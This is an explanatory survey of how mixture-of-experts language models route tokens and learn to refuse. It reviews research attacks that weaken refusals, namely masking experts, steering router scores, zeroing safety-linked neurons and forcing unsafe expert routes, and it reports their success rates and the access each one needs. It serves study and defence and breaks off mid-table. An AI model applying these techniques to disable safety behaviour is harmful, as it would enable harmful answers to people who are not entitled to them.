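# Safety alignment in mixture-of-experts language models: expert routing, attacks on it, and defences

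## How mixture-of-experts models work and how they learn to refuse

Safety alignment means training a language model to decline harmful requests while still answering ordinary ones. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, each token, a word or piece of a word, passes through only a few of the many parallel sub-networks in a layer. Many of the largest models with public weights have this design. It makes alignment harder to reason about, because partly different parameters process each request. Researchers disagree about whether an MoE model's refusals depend on particular sub-networks, on what happens inside whichever ones run, or on the network as a whole, so they build different defences.

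A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so doubling its size roughly doubles the computation. An MoE model needs less computation than a dense model of the same size because it uses only some of its parameters for each token. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer et al., 2017) introduced the sparse form that language models now use. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, Qwen3's MoE models performed about as well as its dense ones when trained on the same pretraining data, while using about a fifth as many parameters per token. Every expert still has to be stored in memory, whether or not it runs.

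### From the transformer layer to the expert layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each token has a vector, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it twice. In Mixtral 8x7B, an MoE model that Mistral AI released in December 2023, the vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers.

The first addition comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The second comes from a feed-forward network, which works on each token alone: it expands the vector to a greater width, applies a non-linear function and projects the result back. If *h* is the vector entering a layer, *x* the vector after attention and *h′* the vector leaving the layer, then

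$$x = h + \text{Attention}(h), \qquad h' = x + \text{FFN}(x)$$

The equations leave out normalisation, which rescales the vector between steps. Both components add to the stream instead of overwriting it, so information added by an early layer can reach every later layer. Evidence that a request is harmful could therefore enter through attention, the feed-forward network, or both.

An MoE layer leaves attention as it is and replaces the feed-forward network with *N* parallel ones, the experts. Each has its own weights. A small component, the router, scores the experts for each token and picks the top few. It usually consists of a single matrix with one row of weights, $w_i$, for each expert *i*. Multiplying that row by the token's vector gives a raw score, the router logit:

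$$r_i = w_i \cdot x$$

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{r_j}}$$

Top-k routing keeps the set *S* of the *k* experts with the highest scores. The remaining experts do not run. The layer multiplies each chosen expert's output by a weight $g_i$, adds the results together, and adds that sum to the residual stream:

$$y = \sum_{i \in S} g_i\,E_i(x), \qquad h' = x + y$$

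Designs differ over the weights. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, describe the basic form, in which $g_i$ is simply $p_i$, so the chosen weights add up to less than one. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, instead take the softmax over the selected logits alone:

$$g_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{r_j}}$$

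This renormalisation gives the same result as dividing each chosen $p_i$ by the sum of the chosen $p_i$. It changes how much weight each chosen expert gets, but not which experts run.

### One token, four experts

For example, if a layer has four experts, *k* = 2, and logits of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, the full softmax gives probabilities of about 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03. The router picks experts 1 and 2. Renormalising over those two gives weights of 7.39/10.11 and 2.72/10.11, or about 0.73 and 0.27.

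Suppose that a slightly different input raises the third logit from 0.5 to 1.1 and leaves the others unchanged. Expert 3 overtakes expert 2, so the layer runs experts 1 and 3, with weights of about 0.71 and 0.29. The rise has no effect on the renormalised output until the logit passes 1.0. Expert 2 supplies 27 per cent of the mixture when the logit is 0.99 and none when it is 1.01. In a dense feed-forward network, by contrast, a small enough change in the input always produces a small change in the output.

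The effect of the switch depends on what the two experts compute. If expert 3 has learned much the same function as expert 2, the output barely changes. But if only one of them contributes to refusing, rewording a request without changing how dangerous it is could in principle change whether the model refuses.

The number of sets that a router can pick in one layer is the binomial coefficient

$$\binom{N}{k} = \frac{N!}{k!\,(N-k)!}$$

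Mixtral picks 2 of 8 experts, which allows 28 possible sets of experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B picks 8 of 128, which allows about 1.4 trillion. Its name refers to its roughly 30 billion total parameters and 3 billion active per token. Much of this growth in the number of sets comes from splitting experts into smaller ones. In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) compared a layer that runs 2 of 16 experts, with 120 possible sets, to one that splits each expert into four and runs 8 of 64. The split keeps the parameter count and computation the same but raises the number of possible sets to 4,426,165,368.

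The router in each layer chooses experts separately for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers, so a single token activates 384 of its 6,144 routed experts, and a 200-token answer involves 9,600 routing decisions. Most of the possible combinations of experts probably never occur, because the router's scores follow regularities in text, but nobody can check a model's refusals for every combination that does.

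### Models that use the design

*SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-OSS, Llama 4, Qwen3.5, Nemotron-3 and Mixtral among the widely deployed models with MoE layers. The sizes below for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and for Qwen3-30B-A3B come from *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026), and those for Google's Gemma 4 come from Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Kimi K3* (2026) describe two much larger Chinese models, and *GC-MoE K3* (2026) adds details of Kimi K3's expert layer.

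| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Routed experts per layer | Picked per token | Shared experts | Possible sets in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 13 billion | 8 | 2 | 0 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.9 billion | 3.6 billion | 32 | 4 | 0 | 35,960 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion | 128 | 8 | 0 | 1.4 trillion |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 25.2 billion | 3.8 billion | 128 | 8 | 1 | 1.4 trillion |
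| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 384 | 6 | 1 | 4.3 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 896 | 16 | 2 | about 7 × 10³³ |

Safety experiments mostly use the smaller models, together with research models such as OLMoE, which picks 8 of 64 experts. The largest current models also differ from these in design. In DeepSeek-V4's first three MoE layers, for example, a fixed function of the token's identity determines the experts, instead of a learned score. The same token goes to the same experts whatever surrounds it, so the choice of experts in those layers cannot depend on whether the sentence is dangerous.

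### Shared experts and load balancing

A routed expert runs only when the router picks it. Dai and colleagues noticed a waste in layers made up entirely of such experts: tokens that go to different experts often need the same common knowledge, so several experts learn it separately. Their remedy was to set some experts aside to run on every token, whatever the router decides. With these shared experts the layer's output becomes

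$$y = \sum_{s} E^{\text{shared}}_s(x) + \sum_{i \in S} g_i\,E_i(x)$$

Dai and colleagues kept the computation constant by using one fewer routed expert per token for each shared expert they added. Developers have not settled whether to use shared experts. Qwen's engineers used them in Qwen2.5 and dropped them in Qwen3, but Meng and colleagues list Qwen3.5 among the models that have them. In Kimi K3, the shared experts process the full vector of 7,168 numbers, while the routed experts process a compressed version half as wide. No routing decision can switch a shared expert off, so some defences train safety into shared experts.

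Training must also keep the router from overusing a few experts. An expert that receives more tokens early in training improves faster, so the router tends to send it still more, while the others stay weak. Dai and colleagues describe the extreme case, routing collapse, in which the model always selects the same few experts. Uneven routing also slows a model whose experts are on different chips, because the chips with few tokens to process must wait for the others to finish.

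The usual correction is an extra term in the training loss. In the version that Dai and colleagues use, with only routed experts counted,

$$L_{\text{balance}} = \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

Here $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives expert *i*, and $f_i$ is the share of tokens that go to that expert, scaled so that an even spread gives 1. The constant α sets the weight of balance relative to the main task of predicting text. With even routing, the sum equals 1. If the router sent every token to the same 2 of 8 experts and gave those two all the probability, the sum would be 4. Training therefore lowers the probabilities of overused experts.

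The effect of load balancing depends on which tokens it is measured over. *Function Over Form* (2026), which compares several balancing methods, distinguishes a loss that each device computes on its own portion of the data from one that pools each expert's token counts across devices. The pooled loss still spreads the work but lets related text cluster in the same experts. Qwen3's developers chose it to encourage specialisation.

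DeepSeek-V4 uses only a slight balancing loss and relies mainly on a bias for each expert, which rises when the expert is underused and falls when it is overused. The router adds this bias to the expert's score when it picks the top *k*. Kimi K3's router also adds such a bias, and *GC-MoE K3* specifies that the bias affects only the selection, while the weights come from the original scores. Adding a constant to an expert's score is thus a normal part of how some of these models work. Router steering, in which someone changes router scores while the model runs to favour or skip chosen experts, can use the same arithmetic.

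### What the experts specialise in

Despite their name, the experts in Mixtral do not seem to specialise in subjects such as biology or law. Jiang and colleagues ran text from different sources through the model and counted how often each expert handled it in the first, middle and last layers. The distributions were very similar for physics and mathematics papers in LaTeX, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Only a set of synthetic mathematics problems had a marginally different distribution.

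They did see patterns that looked more like grammar and formatting. The word "self" in Python code often went through the same expert, as did indentation in code. Neighbouring tokens also tended to share experts. In the middle layer, consecutive tokens had the same first-choice expert 24 to 28 per cent of the time, depending on the source of the text, compared with 12.5 per cent for random assignment. In the first layer, the figure was close to random.

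An older paper, *ST-MoE* (2022), reports a similar result for language. In a model trained on many languages, some experts specialised in things such as numbers, but none specialised in a language. The paper links this to load balancing. If a batch of text is mostly in one language, the router has to spread that language across all the experts to satisfy the load-balancing loss.

Mixtral's result may not hold for models with many small experts, which have more room to specialise. Marbut and colleagues cite studies in which routers did tend to send tokens from particular domains and languages to particular experts, and another in which tokens with the same word sense shared experts more often than tokens with different senses. This matters for safety because a router that responded only to syntax would send a harmful request and a harmless one of the same form along much the same path, so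 the difference in the answers would have to come from something other than routing.

### Safety training

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, but the model does not yet refuse any kind of request consistently. Developers then teach it to refuse through safety training, alongside training in conversation and other skills. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, which are refusals when the request is harmful. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers to the same request to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and is rewarded for good ones.

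Developers combine these methods in different ways. Jiang and colleagues trained the conversational version of Mixtral with supervised fine-tuning followed by Direct Preference Optimization, a common form of preference training. Qwen3's largest models went through four stages, two for reasoning and two for broader behaviour, ending with general reinforcement learning. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, then trained a single model to match more than ten of these specialists. *DeepSeek-V4* also calls the specialists "experts", but they are complete models, unlike the experts inside an MoE layer.

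The standard training objectives score only the text that comes out. They do not specify which part of the network should produce a refusal. The routing does, however, affect which parts can learn from a given example. If $\theta_i$ stands for the weights inside routed expert *i*, the gradient that training uses to update them is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i} = \sum_{t\,:\,i \in S_t} g_{i,t}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial y_t}\,\frac{\partial E_i(x_t)}{\partial \theta_i}$$

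where the sum covers only those tokens *t* for which the router picked expert *i*. An expert that never runs on the training examples learns nothing from them. Attention and the shared experts, by contrast, can learn from every token. The router learns too, through the weights $g_{i,t}$. Even when a developer freezes the router, its decisions can shift during safety training, because changes in earlier layers alter the vector it reads.

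Refusal could therefore be learned in several parts of the model at once, and it takes experiments to find out how it is divided among them. Models also differ in how often they refuse, even when no one is attacking them. Siddiky, Zhu and Dong (2026), in *Frequency Is Not Sensitivity*, gave the same 100 malicious prompts to five MoE models. Qwen1.5-MoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B each refused or redirected 94, DeepSeek-MoE 82, Mixtral 58 and OLMoE 34.

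Because a model writes one token at a time, a refusal often shows in the first word or so. Marbut and colleagues use this for a quick measurement that needs no full answer. They add up the probability *R* of a small set of tokens that typically open a refusal, and compute

$$\text{refusal score} = \log R - \log(1 - R)$$

The score is positive when a refusal opening is more likely than not. It is a rough guide, since a model can open with an apology and then comply.

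### Jailbreaks and how researchers count them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Some researchers, Marbut and colleagues among them, use the word more broadly and include changes to the model's internals. The standard measure of any such attack is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that the model answers under attack:

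$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{harmful requests answered}}{\text{harmful requests tried}}$$

It is difficult to decide whether a model has answered a request, because an attack that damages the model may stop it refusing but leave it producing nonsense. Marbut and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to classify each output as a refusal, a full response or a non-response, which included incoherent text. On a sample of 750 outputs, six human raters agreed with its judgement of attack success 85 per cent of the time. Siddiky and colleagues labelled their outputs by hand and also used a separate category for degraded text. Two studies with different judges can report different rates for the same behaviour, so an ASR is hard to interpret without knowing which judge was used.

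An ASR also needs to be compared with how often the model fails to refuse without an attack. OLMoE failed to refuse 66 of Siddiky and colleagues' prompts with no attack, so an ASR of 70 per cent on that model would be much weaker evidence of an effective attack than the same figure on Qwen3. Test sets are also often small. On 100 prompts, a measured rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, which is wider than some of the gaps between methods. A model can also get a low ASR by refusing everything, so careful evaluations measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

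### Four levels of access

The real danger an attack demonstrates depends on what the attacker must control. A company runs a hosted model on its own machines, and customers reach it through a website or a programming interface. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its parameters.

Prompting is the only method of attack open to everyone, and it applies equally to hosted and open-weight models. The attacker writes text and reads the replies, typically without seeing the router's scores. The words of a prompt affect routing because the router's input is vectors computed from them, but prompting gives an outsider no direct control over which experts are chosen.

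An attacker with access to training data can supply examples for the model's further training. Anyone with an open-weight model and enough computing power can do this. For a hosted model, the attacker usually needs a fine-tuning service, where customers upload examples and the company runs the training. The company can then screen the data and test the result. Meng and colleagues study malicious fine-tuning among other threats, but they assume the attacker already has the weights, so their success rates do not apply directly to a hosted service.

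Someone who controls the serving software, the program that loads the weights and runs the model, can steer the router without changing any stored parameters. Siddiky and colleagues did this by lowering the router logits of selected experts so that the model effectively never picked them. A checksum, which detects changes in a file, would not reveal this because the weights stay the same. On a hosted model, only the operator or an intruder in the operator's systems can do this. A company that rents out an open-weight model can do it too, but its customers can only send prompts.

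An attacker with access to the weights can read, edit or delete any part of the model, and also has the two preceding kinds of control. Getting this access to a hosted model would take theft or an insider. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has it, limited mainly by their hardware. Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, announced on its Kimi website that it would release the full weights by 27 July 2026. At half a byte per parameter, a copy takes up about 1.4 terabytes. Marbut and colleagues, whose own method needs access to the model's internals, note that such methods cannot immediately be used against frontier models with private weights, and value them mainly for what they reveal about how refusal works. Developers can change a hosted model at any time, but those who release open weights have a harder problem because they cannot recall copies already downloaded.

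## The view that safety depends on a few experts and on the router reaching them

Some researchers hold that safety training leaves most of an MoE model's ability to refuse harmful requests in a few experts, or in a few units inside them (the location claim). They also hold that the model refuses a harmful request only if the router sends the request's tokens through those experts, so a change in routing can prevent the refusal (the routing claim). An experiment can support one claim without supporting the other.

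Both claims are plausible because a routed expert learns only from the tokens that reach it. Safety training may therefore leave some experts almost unchanged, and the model might answer a harmful request that is routed only to those experts.

### Positional vulnerability

Lai, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEx*, named this weakness "positional vulnerability", meaning that safe behaviour relies on experts at particular positions in particular layers. To find these experts, they compared three sets of prompts: plain harmful requests, the same requests rewritten as jailbreaks, and harmless requests.

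For each set, they measured how often each expert ran while the model answered. An expert might rank high only because of the prompts sampled, for example if many were about fraud, so they adapted a statistical method called stability selection. They drew several samples, ranked the experts separately in each, and kept only those that came near the top every time.

If *H* is the stable set of experts for plain harmful requests and *J* the stable set for the jailbroken versions, the two groups that interested them are

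$$\text{detection group} = H \cap J, \qquad \text{control group} = H \setminus J$$

The detection group runs often whether or not a jailbreak disguises the request, so Lai and colleagues interpreted it as the group that recognises harmful content. The control group runs often for undisguised requests but drops out of the top ranks for jailbroken ones, so they interpreted it as the group that produces the refusal.

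For the detection group, they trained a simple classifier on each expert's output to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. These classifiers did better than ones trained on randomly chosen experts nearby. This shows that the outputs contain information about whether a prompt is harmful, but not that the rest of the model uses it. For the control group, they masked the experts, which stopped the router from selecting them, and counted refusals again.

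| Model | Experts masked | Routed experts in the model | Refusals before | Refusals after masking | Refusals under jailbreak, nothing masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 | 6,144 | 93.6% | 71.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 | 1,440 | 87.4% | 65.0% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 5 | 1,728 | 85.2% | 64.4% | 52.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 | 256 | 70.8% | 51.2% | 47.0% |

The "22%" that Lai and colleagues report for Qwen3-30B-A3B is therefore a fall of 22 percentage points in the refusal rate, after masking about 0.2 per cent of the experts. The choice of experts mattered. When Lai and colleagues skipped the stability step, they masked 15 experts instead of 12, but the refusal rate fell by only 7 points. If masking any frequently used experts had the same effect, masking 15 should have lowered the rate at least as much as masking 12.

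The table also limits the claim, because Qwen3-30B-A3B still refused more than seven requests in ten with its control group masked, and ordinary jailbreaks cut refusals by more than twice as much as masking did. Some of the masked experts may also do general work, since the definition excludes experts that are often active on jailbroken requests but not those often active on harmless ones, although Lai and colleagues found that harmless and plain harmful requests produced similar patterns.

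They also argued that the MoE design itself makes models fragile. Jailbreaks lowered the refusal rate of Qwen3-30B-A3B by 48.4 points, but that of the dense Qwen3-32B by only 27.8. But the dense model uses about ten times as many parameters for each token, so the difference may not come from routing.

### Steering towards refusal and away from it

If certain experts promote refusal, favouring them should make a model safer and skipping them should make it less safe. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, using a method called SteerMoE. They paired each harmful request with a refusal and with a harmful answer, and compared how often each expert ran on the two replies. They then steered the router towards the experts linked to one kind of reply and away from those linked to the other. The router filled the remaining places with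 the other experts it scored highest.

The largest reported changes in safety were a gain of 20 percentage points, a loss of 41 points from steering alone, and a loss of 100 points from combining steering with a known jailbreak. Each figure comes from one model on one test. Llama Guard 3, a model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, judged the replies.

- The gain of 20 is for Qwen3-30B-A3B under a role-play jailbreak, where safe replies rose from 7 to 27 per cent.
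- The loss of 41 is for Mixtral on 100 malicious instructions, where safe replies fell from 66 to 25 per cent.
- The loss of 100 is for GPT-OSS-120B, a larger relative of GPT-OSS-20B, where safe replies fell from 100 per cent to none.

The total loss is striking because neither method alone did much to GPT-OSS-120B. The model replied safely to all 50 harmful requests in the test set under the jailbreak and to 90 per cent under steering, but to none under both. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE behaved in the same way, with 96 per cent of replies safe under the jailbreak, 94 per cent under steering and none under both. Fifty requests is a small sample, but even if the true share of safe replies under both methods were as high as 6 per cent, the collapse would be almost complete.

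Fayyaz and colleagues infer that the router handles safety as a separate task, using "a sparse subnetwork of experts". In their account, a jailbreak weakens the model's refusal, and a small shift in routing then makes the model comply. They found the experts most strongly linked to safety mainly in the middle layers.

In the same experiments, when steering was the only attack, the four models still gave safe replies to the 50 requests between 60 and 94 per cent of the time. When steering favoured the safe experts instead, Qwen3 still gave unsafe replies to 73 per cent of the jailbroken requests.

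The side effects looked small. Every model still answered 100 harmless requests containing alarming verbs, so the safer setting did not cause over-refusal on that test. A separate language model rated fluency on harmless prompts at 96 out of 100 or better for the four models in the main results. But fluency is a weak test, because text can be fluent without being a useful answer to a harmful request.

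### Neurons inside the experts

Masking acts on whole experts. Wu, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *GateBreaker*, instead targeted the neurons that produce an expert's intermediate values. They took experts that ran often on harmful prompts, identified neurons in them that were more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, and set those neurons' outputs to zero while the model ran.

Some proponents of this view argue that pretraining gives a model the ability to describe harmful procedures, and that safety training then adds a local adjustment that blocks this ability without erasing it. They compare the adjustment to a gatekeeper, and expect that disabling it will bring back the old behaviour and leave most other skills intact.

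Wu and colleagues disabled no more than 2.9 per cent of the neurons in the targeted expert layers, according to the version of their paper published at USENIX Security in 2026. The average attack success rate across eight models rose from 7.4 to 64.9 per cent. The share of harmful requests that GPT-OSS-20B answered rose from 1.6 to 80.2 per cent. Two classifiers judged the replies, and a person checked them for gibberish.

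*GateBreaker* is most useful for its controls. When the researchers disabled the same number of neurons at random across all experts, the average ASR was 7.8 per cent, almost the same as with no attack. Disabling random neurons within the chosen experts gave 11.8 per cent. ASR also rose steadily as the researchers reduced the selected neurons' activity further, from 22.4 per cent with a reduction of about a third to 45.0 per cent with a reduction of about two-thirds. These results are hard to explain unless the selected neurons contribute to refusal.

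Wu and colleagues also took the neurons they had found in one model and disabled them in versions that other developers had fine-tuned for work such as mathematics, marketing and Italian. The average ASR rose from about 18 to about 68 per cent, so fine-tuning had evidently left much of the refusal mechanism in the same neurons. One of these models, a coding version of Qwen1.5-MoE, already answered 88.9 per cent of harmful requests before they disabled any neurons.

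Wu and colleagues nevertheless describe safety as a distributed function and write, "A dedicated 'safety expert' may not exist". In GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-MoE, the experts used most on harmful prompts were also used heavily on harmless ones. Their other results fit this view. Disabling neurons in only the first half of the layers brought the average ASR to 40.8 per cent, and targeting a third as many experts brought it to 37.0 per cent. The neurons are a small share of the total but are spread across many experts and every depth.

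Four of the eight models have shared experts. Wu and colleagues disabled neurons in the routed and the shared experts separately.

| Model | ASR with no attack | Routed experts only | Shared experts only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5.1% | 13.1% | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 22.0% | 48.6% | 14.1% | 53.6% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 10.9% | 68.4% | 39.9% | 76.9% |
| OpenPangu-Pro-MoE-72B | 6.1% | 24.9% | 50.2% | 73.1% |

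In Qwen1.5-MoE and OpenPangu, refusal depended more on the shared experts than on the routed ones. The router cannot skip a shared expert, so these two models support the claim that safety depends on a few experts but weaken the claim that it depends on the router reaching them. In DeepSeek-MoE, by contrast, disabling neurons in the shared experts alone made the model answer fewer harmful requests.

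### Routes that avoid refusal

*GateBreaker* tests whether safety depends on a few experts, and leaves the router's settings unchanged. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Models, Sparse Safety*, test whether safety depends on the router reaching the right experts by changing only which experts it can pick. They define a route as the sequence of expert choices across the layers, and call a route unsafe if forcing the model to follow it makes a harmful answer more likely. DeepSeek-V2-Lite picks 6 of 64 experts, which allows about 75 million sets in a single layer, so safety training can have covered only a tiny fraction of the possible routes.

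In one experiment they fixed the expert choices in 5 of that model's 25 MoE layers, using the same choices for every question. This raised the ASR on JailbreakBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, from 0.15 to 0.79, as judged by GPT-4o. Random choices in five layers gave an ASR of 0.24. A route they built from a different collection of requests still gave 0.69, so most of the effect did not come from fitting the route to the test questions.

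Three other models changed less. Mixtral rose from 0.40 to 0.68, Qwen1.5-MoE from 0.07 to 0.37, and OLMoE from zero to 0.34. These rates depend heavily on the set-up. OLMoE started at zero here, but it failed to refuse most of the malicious prompts that Siddiky and colleagues tried.

In another experiment, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (ICML 2026) fitted a separate route to each question. They report an average ASR across the four models of 0.90 on JailbreakBench and 0.98 on AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests.

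Jiang, Huang and colleagues give two reasons why unsafe routes exist. The features that control refusal are concentrated in certain layers, so changing the experts there has a large effect. The router also uses experts unevenly, so safety training reaches some of them much more than others. If so, preventing the router from choosing the badly trained experts should make the model safer. They tested this on DeepSeek-V2-Lite by blocking the experts on its unsafe route and then attacking the model with two jailbreak methods that change only the prompt. On JailbreakBench, the attack success rate fell from 0.38 to 0.02 for one method and from 0.60 to 0.44 for the other. This is good evidence for the routing claim because it suggests that the same experts matter even when nobody tampers with the router. They warn that an adaptive attack could get around the block.

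In the same month, te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026) reported in *Large Language Lobotomy* that switching off experts, typically fewer than a fifth of those in a layer, raised the average attack success rate across eight models from 7.3 to 70.4 per cent.

### The inference from disabling to location

These researchers reason in much the same way. Let *R* be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, and let *A* be a small set of its parts. The effect of disabling *A* is

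$$D(A) = R(\text{model}) - R(\text{model without } A)$$

If *D*(*A*) is large, they conclude that refusal depended on *A*. The argument is stronger when disabling a random set *B* of the same size has little effect, so that *D*(*A*) is much larger than *D*(*B*). *GateBreaker* and the five-layer experiment on DeepSeek-V2-Lite meet this standard. *SAFEx* comes closer to it than a simple before-and-after comparison, because of the 15 experts that mattered less.

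The inference shows that *A* affected refusal in this model and on these requests while everything else stayed in place, but not that refusal is located in *A*. Suppose attention in an early layer detects that a request is dangerous, an expert in a middle layer passes the signal on, and later layers produce the refusal. Disabling any one of the three would remove the refusal. An experimenter who disabled only experts would find the one in the middle and might mistake it for the whole mechanism.

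Redundancy causes the opposite mistake. If two experts can each produce a refusal, disabling only one changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. Qwen1.5-MoE shows signs of this. Disabling neurons in its routed experts raised the ASR by 8 points, and disabling neurons in its shared experts raised it by 37. Disabling both raised it by almost 53, more than the sum of the separate effects, so each group seems to have partly compensated for the loss of the other.

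To show that *A* is sufficient, a researcher would have to remove safety training from everything except *A* and find that the model still refused. Masking experiments do not test this. The nearest evidence comes from SteerMoE, which tried to make models safer by favouring particular experts. This helped in most cases, but even the largest gain, on Qwen3, left the model unsafe on most of the jailbroken requests.

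### Damage, substitution and search

An altered model may stop refusing simply because it no longer works properly. The random controls rule out the possibility that any damage of the same size would have this effect, but they do not show that the chosen parts serve only safety. Wu and colleagues tested their altered models on five standard language and reasoning tasks. Average scores fell by 2 to 7 points, but DeepSeek-MoE dropped from 75.1 to 51.3 per cent at judging whether sentences are grammatical, and Phi-3.5-MoE from 63.9 to 43.1 per cent on school science questions.

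The five-layer route in DeepSeek-V2-Lite had a similar side effect. The model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 0.56 to 0.34, though its answers to general questions stayed about as truthful and informative as before. It could still write a usable answer to a harmful request, so the loss of refusal was real, but the experts left off the route evidently contributed to other abilities too.

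Masking an expert also brings in a substitute, because the router still has to choose *k* experts. A poorly trained substitute could cause the harmful answer even if the masked expert had no special role. Changes in one layer also alter the inputs to later routers, and so the experts chosen there. Disabling neurons avoids the direct substitution, which is one reason to give *GateBreaker* more weight than expert masking on the location claim.

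The very high success rates for unsafe routes, 0.90 and 0.98, show that such routes exist, but they are weak evidence of how much the model's refusal depends on a few experts. Each question gets its own route, chosen from an enormous number of combinations over several attempts. A search with that much freedom may find a route that produces a harmful answer even if safety isn't concentrated anywhere. The five-layer result is better evidence, because one fixed change worked across many questions.

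Expert-level effects look more modest when methods are compared on the same models. Jiang, Huang and colleagues ran several methods on their four models, which had an average ASR of 0.16 with no attack. *SAFEx* masking raised this to 0.31 and SteerMoE to 0.50, but a method that only rewrites the prompt reached 0.47, about the same as SteerMoE. When Wu and colleagues repeated *SAFEx* masking on GPT-OSS-20B, the ASR was 0.064. Both groups were comparing older methods with their own, so they may not have got the best results the older ones can give.

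Wu and colleagues also removed whole experts, and the results do not fit the simple view that only a few experts matter. On GPT-OSS-20B, the ASR reached 73.8 per cent only after they removed a quarter of the experts in every layer. On Mixtral, the ASR was 56.9 per cent when they removed one of the eight experts in each layer, but 33.5 per cent when they removed four. Removing half the experts may impair the model too much for it to write an answer that a judge would count as harmful.

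These tests support the location claim better than the routing claim. Small sets of neurons contribute far more to refusal than random sets of the same size. It is less certain that refusal normally depends on the router choosing particular experts. *Understanding Safety-Sensitive Expert Behavior in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety behaviour can change with little change in routing. Marbut and colleagues found that routing statistics did not reliably predict which interventions would suppress refusal.

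### What the attacker has to control

Almost all these interventions require control of the serving software, which customers of a hosted model do not have. Wu and colleagues describe their attacker as someone who runs a copy of the model for malicious purposes or has compromised the systems that serve it. The attack that completely removed GPT-OSS-120B's safety needed the same kind of control as well as the jailbreak prompt.

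Anyone who downloads an open-weight model such as GPT-OSS or Qwen3 can control its routing directly, but could also retrain the model to comply. The new danger is therefore mainly that these methods take little effort, since they need no training. For hosted models, the practical question is whether a prompt alone can make the router choose an unsafe route. *RouteHijack* (2026) presents such an attack, which also relies on the premise that safety-related behaviour sits in a small subset of experts.

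## The view that routing follows topic and refusal happens inside the experts

*RASET* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation of why small parts of a model can matter so much to refusal while routing statistics predict it poorly. It argues that the router chooses experts by a request's topic, whether or not the request is harmful, and that refusal arises inside the experts that handle that topic. On this view, a question about making a poison would go to much the same experts as a question about treating poisoning, but those experts would process the two differently.

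If routing follows topic and refusal happens inside the experts, switching a model from refusal to compliance should change its routing far less than switching the subject of the request does. The two switches should change routing about as much as each other if the model instead refuses by sending harmful requests along a separate route.

### How the same experts can answer or refuse

In Mixtral, the router turns a vector of 4,096 numbers into eight logits. If *W* is the router's matrix, a change *δ* to the vector *x* leaves every logit as it was whenever *Wδ* = 0:

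$$W(x + \delta) = Wx + W\delta = Wx$$

*W* has eight rows, so at most eight independent directions in the vector affect the choice of experts in that layer, and at least 4,088 do not. The experts receive the whole vector, so a signal that a request is dangerous could change an expert's output without affecting whether that expert runs.

In *RARE*, a later paper from the same group, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested whether behaviour can change in this way. They altered the internal vectors of six MoE models to make them comply with harmful requests. When the alteration could change the routing, the average ASR was 14.6 per cent, against 8.9 per cent with no attack. When they kept the routing close to the original, the same alteration gave 53.3 per cent. Behaviour can evidently change a great deal while the routing stays nearly the same. But the altered vector also feeds attention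 in later layers, so the experiment does not show that refusal happens inside the experts.

### Two measures of routing

Zhang and colleagues compared routing with two measures. The first, Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares the router's probabilities for two texts at the same token position and layer. If *p* and *q* are the two sets of probabilities and *m* is their average, then

$$\text{JSD}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

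The result is averaged over tokens and layers. It is 0 when the probabilities are identical. The logarithms here are base 2, so the maximum is 1, which occurs when no expert has a nonzero probability in both texts.

The second measure is the number of top-eight experts that two texts share in a layer. The researchers ranked the experts for each text by routing weight, summed over all its tokens. Two random lists of eight would share an average of two experts in GPT-OSS-20B, which has 32 per layer, and 0.5 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128.

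### Three comparisons

In the first probe, the researchers paired each harmful prompt with a refusal and with a compliant answer. They fed both to the model as though it had written them, and recorded the routing over each answer. As a control, they compared the routing for refusals of different harmful prompts.

| Model | Overlap, refusal and compliance | Overlap, two refusals | Divergence, refusal and compliance | Divergence, two refusals |
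|---|---|---|---|---|
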